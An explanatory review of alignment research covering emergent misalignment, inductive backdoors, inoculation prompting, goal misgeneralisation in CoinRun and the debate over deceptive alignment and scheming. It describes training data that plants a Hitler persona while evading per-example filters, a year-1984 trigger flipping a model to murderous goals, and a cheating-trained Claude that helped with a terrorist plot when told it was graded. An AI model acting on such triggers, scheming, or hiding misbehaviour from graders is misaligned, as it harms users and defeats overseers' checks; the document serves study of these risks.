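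Betley, Cocola and colleagues took this further in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) by training a model to give old names for birds, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. In other conversations, the model then behaved as though it were living in the 19th century. It named the telegraph as a major recent invention and, according to Astral Codex Ten, said that a woman's place is in the home. The training examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from the 19th century would", and the model learned at least part of the broader rule.

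The same researchers wrote 90 questions and answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Training on the full set led the model to adopt a Hitler persona and become broadly misaligned. No single answer was harmful or enough to identify Hitler, so a filter that checks training examples one at a time would not catch any of them.

A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. Usually the training data contain both the trigger and the bad behaviour, but here the researchers produced a backdoor with neither in the training data. They trained a model on the good goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The model could have learned this connection only in pretraining, which makes this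 the clearest case of the prior supplying something the fine-tuning data lack.

### Accounting for the bad behaviour during training

If a legitimate reason for insecure code limits the damage, developers might be able to supply one. Two teams proposed this in October 2025 and called it *inoculation prompting*. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour but leave the answers in the data unchanged. They remove the instruction when the model is in use.

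Tan and colleagues first tested the technique on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 to do both. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, unpopular tastes and examples of cheating on tasks. Misalignment almost disappeared in all three, but the models kept the narrow behaviour they were trained on, including writing insecure code.

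The instruction's wording has to account for the behaviour. An instruction about writing code with subtle errors worked, but a similar one that didn't mention errors had no effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that a suitable instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves less for the model to learn. With cross-entropy loss, the push on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If an instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.60, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.40, which removes much of the pressure to change the model's general behaviour.

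Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction of this account in *Inoculation Prompting*. If the account is right, instructions that draw out more of the bad behaviour before training should also prevent more of it afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four experiments on cheating at programming, agreeing with wrong answers, relying on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, and writing abusive replies. In a fifth case, none of the instructions made the original model cheat, yet they still reduced cheating after training, so the account is incomplete. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to draw out misalignment in the original model. Small changes in wording can also matter, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

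According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers at Anthropic found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in the company's production reinforcement learning, and the company has begun to use it when training its Claude models.

But inoculation can hide the behaviour instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* examined models trained on the Hitler data with an inoculation instruction. The original instruction brought the persona back, and so did similar instructions and even an opposite one, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Mixing in harmless data can have the same weakness. A model trained on a mixture with 10% insecure code gave no misaligned answers on the standard test but gave some when the prompt resembled a coding task.

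An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 suggests that bad behaviour can also become tied to a context without any such instruction. According to Astral Codex Ten, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, as an ordinary Claude model would. The researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Testing a fine-tuned model only with ordinary questions can therefore miss this behaviour, so developers should also test it with prompts that resemble its training tasks.

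## Can good behaviour in training come from the wrong rule?

The models that became broadly misaligned had learned from bad or peculiar answers, but a model can also learn the wrong goal from training that rewards only the intended behaviour. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an *agent* (a system that chooses actions) learns a narrow rule about what to aim for, so in new situations it competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

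### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The game generates many layouts, so an agent can't do well by memorising a few sequences of moves.

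The team then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the example to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from *goal misspecification*, in which developers train a system on an objective that doesn't capture what they want. A system can have both problems at once.

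A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels. When the coin's position was random, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent crossing a level often runs into the coin by accident. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' agent collected the coin more often than they estimated an agent would collect an invisible one, so the coin may have had some effect on that agent.

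The team also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall by letting it pass through, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. But the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different wrong goals.

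### How much variety is enough?

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels sharply reduced goal misgeneralisation, and higher percentages reduced it further. Judging by the follow-up's baseline, an agent that only runs right still gets the coin in about half of such levels. At 2%, the wrong rule would therefore have failed in only about one training level in a hundred.

The random positions don't have to cover the whole level either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that an agent trained with coins placed randomly in the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere in the level.

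A maze task needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to that corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The team then offered the agent a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so whether the agent chose wrongly depends on what its developers intended.

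An agent can also learn to pursue something that is only a means to the intended goal. In one game, an agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn such substitute goals because these goals are simpler than the intended one or come up more often.

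### A wrong goal or a lack of skill?

An agent can also score badly in a new situation because its skills no longer work there. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition therefore compares two explanations for the agent's path τ. The path has probability p_agt(τ) if the agent is pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) if it is a "device" with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent earns little reward but p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average.

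They tested the definition on a small grid in which any open square could be the goal. The table gives negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| What the agent does after a change | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
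| Gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The definition separates the cases correctly here, but the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, and it is hard to decide which possible goals to include. A more practical check is to score the agent on the suspected wrong goal, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does. In its version of the keys game, an agent can reach at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that it prioritises keys too much.

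*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states as a lemma that if training can't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, the resulting agent may pursue the other goal outside training. The lemma doesn't give the probability of this, which depends on the inductive bias.

### Language-model agents

The evidence is weaker for agents built on language models. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains how the problem could arise. Fine-tuning on feedback may reward answers that only look correct. Over a long task, even a small difference between the learned goal and the intended one could affect many actions before anyone notices. Developers can train another model to check each step of an agent's reasoning, but the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it can detect an agent with the wrong goal.

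*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents an investment task with conflicting goals, such as high profits and low emissions, and asked them at the end what their goal was. When the only pressure was an earlier switch between goals, the agents that had drifted almost always described a mixture of the two. These goals came from instructions, so the study doesn't show what agents learn from training. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. It did learn its behaviour in training, but largely because the reward was misspecified. Neither study closely matches CoinRun, where the reward was correct and the rival goal was known.

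### Good behaviour as a strategy

Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's goal because the agent had no reason to hide it. A more capable model might behave well in training because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Evan Hubinger calls this *deceptive alignment* in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, and argues that training will produce it by default. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines the same possibility.

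More training examples wouldn't rule out a model with an unintended goal if it behaved correctly on all of them. Inductive bias would then determine whether training produced this model or one with the intended goal.

Hubinger assumes a very capable model whose training is so varied that simple rules such as "go right" no longer work. He considers two views of inductive bias. In the first, the result depends heavily on the path training takes. The model starts with rough goals and gradually learns about the world, including that it is being trained. Hubinger expects it to learn what the developers want before its own goals match that, because improving those goals brings smaller and smaller gains.

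Training could close this gap by correcting the goals or by making the model aim for whatever the developers want. Hubinger thinks that making a rough goal long-term would be a smaller change. The model would then have a reason to do well in training, so that it could pursue the goal afterwards. Its performance would no longer depend on what the goal was, so training would do little to correct the goal.

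The other view is that similar training runs reach much the same solution, whatever path they take. Hubinger argues that simplicity then favours the strategic model. Every capable model needs knowledge of the world and a way to plan, so models differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify their goals. The intended goal may be complicated, but a strategic model can have any long-term goal, even a very simple one, and work out what the developers want when it needs to.

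That extra reasoning takes computation, so a bias towards fast solutions would count against the strategic model. Hubinger doubts that this bias is strong enough. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest models able to fit the training data had the worst test loss. But a model's size limits how much it can store as well as how much it can compute, so the experiment doesn't test speed alone. And on arithmetic, Barron and White's smallest network generalised while their larger ones only memorised.

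Hubinger says that his categories are almost certainly too simple, and that real models will probably be a mixture of them. He also guesses that training only to predict text wouldn't produce deceptive models, so his argument is mainly about later training towards complicated goals.

### Does it matter how many goals would work?

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a *counting argument* as the inference that, because a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. When the argument is applied to scheming, the premise is that many different goals could give a model a reason to behave well in training, while a model that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways to end up with a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously if we know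 little about what training favours. He admits that this version is not especially principled.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning implies neural networks can't generalise. There are 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. Almost every function that gets 992 training sums right gets most of the others wrong, yet networks trained on 992 sums do generalise.

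Networks can represent functions that do well on training data and badly on other data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to learn such functions. These networks got less than 53% of test examples right, compared with 50% for guessing and 98.5% for networks trained in the ordinary way. The bad solutions were often close to the good ones in weight space, but ordinary training didn't find them.

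Hubinger replied that we should count implementations rather than functions, because the same function can be implemented in many ways. Suppose a program has room for 20 bits. A simple rule that needs 5 bits leaves 15 free, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, ways to write it. A lookup table that needs 15 bits leaves 5 free, so there are 32 ways to write it. Even if 16 different tables fit the training data, they have only 512 versions in total, and the rule has 64 times as many. Mingard and colleagues' experiments support the general idea, since random weights produced each simple function much more often than each complex one.

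In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that this kind of counting predicts generalisation but can still favour scheming. If a schemer can have any goal, each possible goal adds another version of a schemer, while a helpful model's design must specify helpfulness, which leaves fewer versions. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation and that this is evidence against scheming, but he thinks the evidence may be very weak.

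Another commenter pointed to the CoinRun result, in which agents mostly learned to get the coin even though many strange policies would also have fitted the 2% of levels with random coins. This is good evidence against the claim that training usually finds a wrong goal just because there are so many wrong goals. It is much weaker evidence about scheming, because the CoinRun agents couldn't reason about their training. Byrnes thinks the counting argument is weak unless models can scheme in this way, and he is unsure how well the idea fits current language models.

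Carlsmith replied with an analogy. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, we would guess that Bob ate at a Chinese restaurant. Learning that he recently played golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses shouldn't change that guess much. Similarly, we can infer little about scheming from the fact that training avoids overfitting, unless we know what property training favours and whether schemers lack it.

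Belrose and Pope argue that scheming requires long chains of reasoning, which are hard for networks to implement, and that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly. A schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it was no longer in training. Partly for these reasons, they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

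The Terminator model weakens the second argument, because telling it that the year was 1984 was enough to switch its goals. This shows that a network can have such a switch, but the model's training was unusual, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary training favours one.

They also doubt that a model has a goal stored separately from the rest of its behaviour. If a "goal" is just a summary of many learned habits, it makes little sense to count the goals that could be stored there. Carlsmith answers that people have explicit goals that explain their actions, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York, and that capable agents might have them too.

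### Claims that experiments could test

Whether counting possibilities can justify a probability is a philosophical question, but Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh such a count. Several premises of the debate are claims about inductive bias that experiments could test.

| Premise | Possible test | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training runs reach the same rule | Train many seeds and compare them on cases that separate the rules | The 100 BERT models differed widely on some of these cases |
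| Simplicity matters more than speed | Offer a short rule that takes many steps and a longer one that takes few, then vary the network's depth | Depth affected which grammar rule transformers learned |
| Models learn about their training before their goals become accurate | Test saved versions of a model for both | No direct evidence in the studies discussed here |
| A strategic goal is a smaller change than a corrected one | Train both kinds of model on purpose and compare their efficiency and stability | Soligo and colleagues made this comparison for broad and narrow misalignment |

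A model trained to scheme may differ from one that develops scheming on its own, so the last test could show which solution is more efficient without showing that ordinary training would find that solution.

### What has grokking research contributed?

Hubinger cites grokking as evidence that the path of training matters little, because a network eventually finds the exact method whatever happens during the plateau. He also cites the BERT experiment as evidence for the opposite view, but says he leans slightly towards the first view.

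In later grokking experiments, networks reliably learned to add when they had enough data, but near the data threshold the outcome depended on the random seed and the starting weights. Gibson and colleagues changed which in-context method their networks learned just by slowing part of one circuit. These results suggest that the path training takes matters most when neither solution has a large advantage.

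Ungrokking shows that training can replace a general rule that still fits every example if another solution becomes more efficient. Longer training therefore favours the intended goal only if that goal is the more efficient solution, and it could favour the strategic solution if that were more efficient instead.

In the position paper *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so generalise differently. They conclude that ordinary testing is not enough to assure safety, and that alignment requires a mathematical account of how the structure of the data shapes the structure inside a model.

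The experiments so far support their premise. Zhong and colleagues couldn't use accuracy to tell which method of addition a network had learned, and one of He and colleagues' networks showed the expected late jump without learning the intended method of reasoning. It is less clear that a general theory is within reach. Even in linear regression, the measure of complexity that Carroll and colleagues used levelled off where their explanation required it to keep growing.

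Rohin Shah, who worked with Varma on the theory of circuit efficiency, said in an online discussion that the team was moving on rather than studying larger models, because the project had taken longer than expected and had been less useful for alignment than they had hoped. He was not greatly surprised, since he expected such research either to produce occasional large successes or to need a lot of progress before it could help with practical proposals.

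He also said that the team's attempts at quantitative predictions had mostly failed. New experiments might take only days or weeks, but working out whether the results generalised could take months or years. The team's experience is a reason not to assume that an explanation of modular addition will soon help to control a language model, though one project isn't enough to judge a field, and Shah's view allows for later success.

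### What would have to carry over?

To use these methods on a larger model, researchers would need to know the general rule they want it to learn. They can write down the right answer to every modular addition problem, but nobody has a comparable formula for being honest or helpful, and human judges can reward an answer that only looks right. Researchers could start with the parts of the problem they can check, such as whether a model correctly reports the result of its own calculation.

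Researchers would also need a rival solution they could measure. Varma and colleagues could train networks that only memorised and compare the weights those networks needed. In CoinRun, researchers can count how often an agent reaches the end of the level without the coin. For a strategic model, the rival could be any of a huge number of goals, and the model's behaviour in training would look the same as good behaviour. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o suggests that researchers can sometimes find part of an unwanted solution inside a model, but they found that feature after the model had started to misbehave.

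Finally, they would have to detect the change from one solution to the other in time to act. Nanda and colleagues' progress measures required the finished network, and Golwala's early signal required held-out examples with correct answers. Neither would be available for a goal that nobody had identified. Hubinger recommends examining models early in training, before they could hide anything, and studying why each update changes the weights the way it does. He warns against waiting until a tool detects deception and then training the model until the tool stops detecting it, because this could teach the model to hide its deception better.
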